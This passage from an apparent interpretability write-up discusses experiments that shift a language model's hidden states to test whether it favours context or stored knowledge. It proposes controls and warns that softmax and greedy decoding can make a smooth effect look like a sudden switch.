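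If the words already written determine whether the model favours context or stored knowledge, all runs on the same text should return to the same leaning as the effect of the edit fades. Doubling the shift should roughly double the effect at each later word, with no threshold at which the behaviour changes. Some effect would remain after step 4, because the three intervening columns have already attended to the edited one, but it should keep fading.

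Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. Shifts of the same length in random directions would show whether the effect depends on the leaning or whether any disturbance of that size would produce it. Continuing generation from the same points without an edit would provide the baseline that Akarlar's experiment lacks.

Evidence for a boundary would have to come from the leanings in step 3, not from the endings. Softmax turns a steadily growing difference in logits into an S-shaped curve of probabilities, and greedy decoding turns it into a sudden switch. A small extra push could therefore change many answers from Paris to Rome even if the model's hidden states have no boundary.
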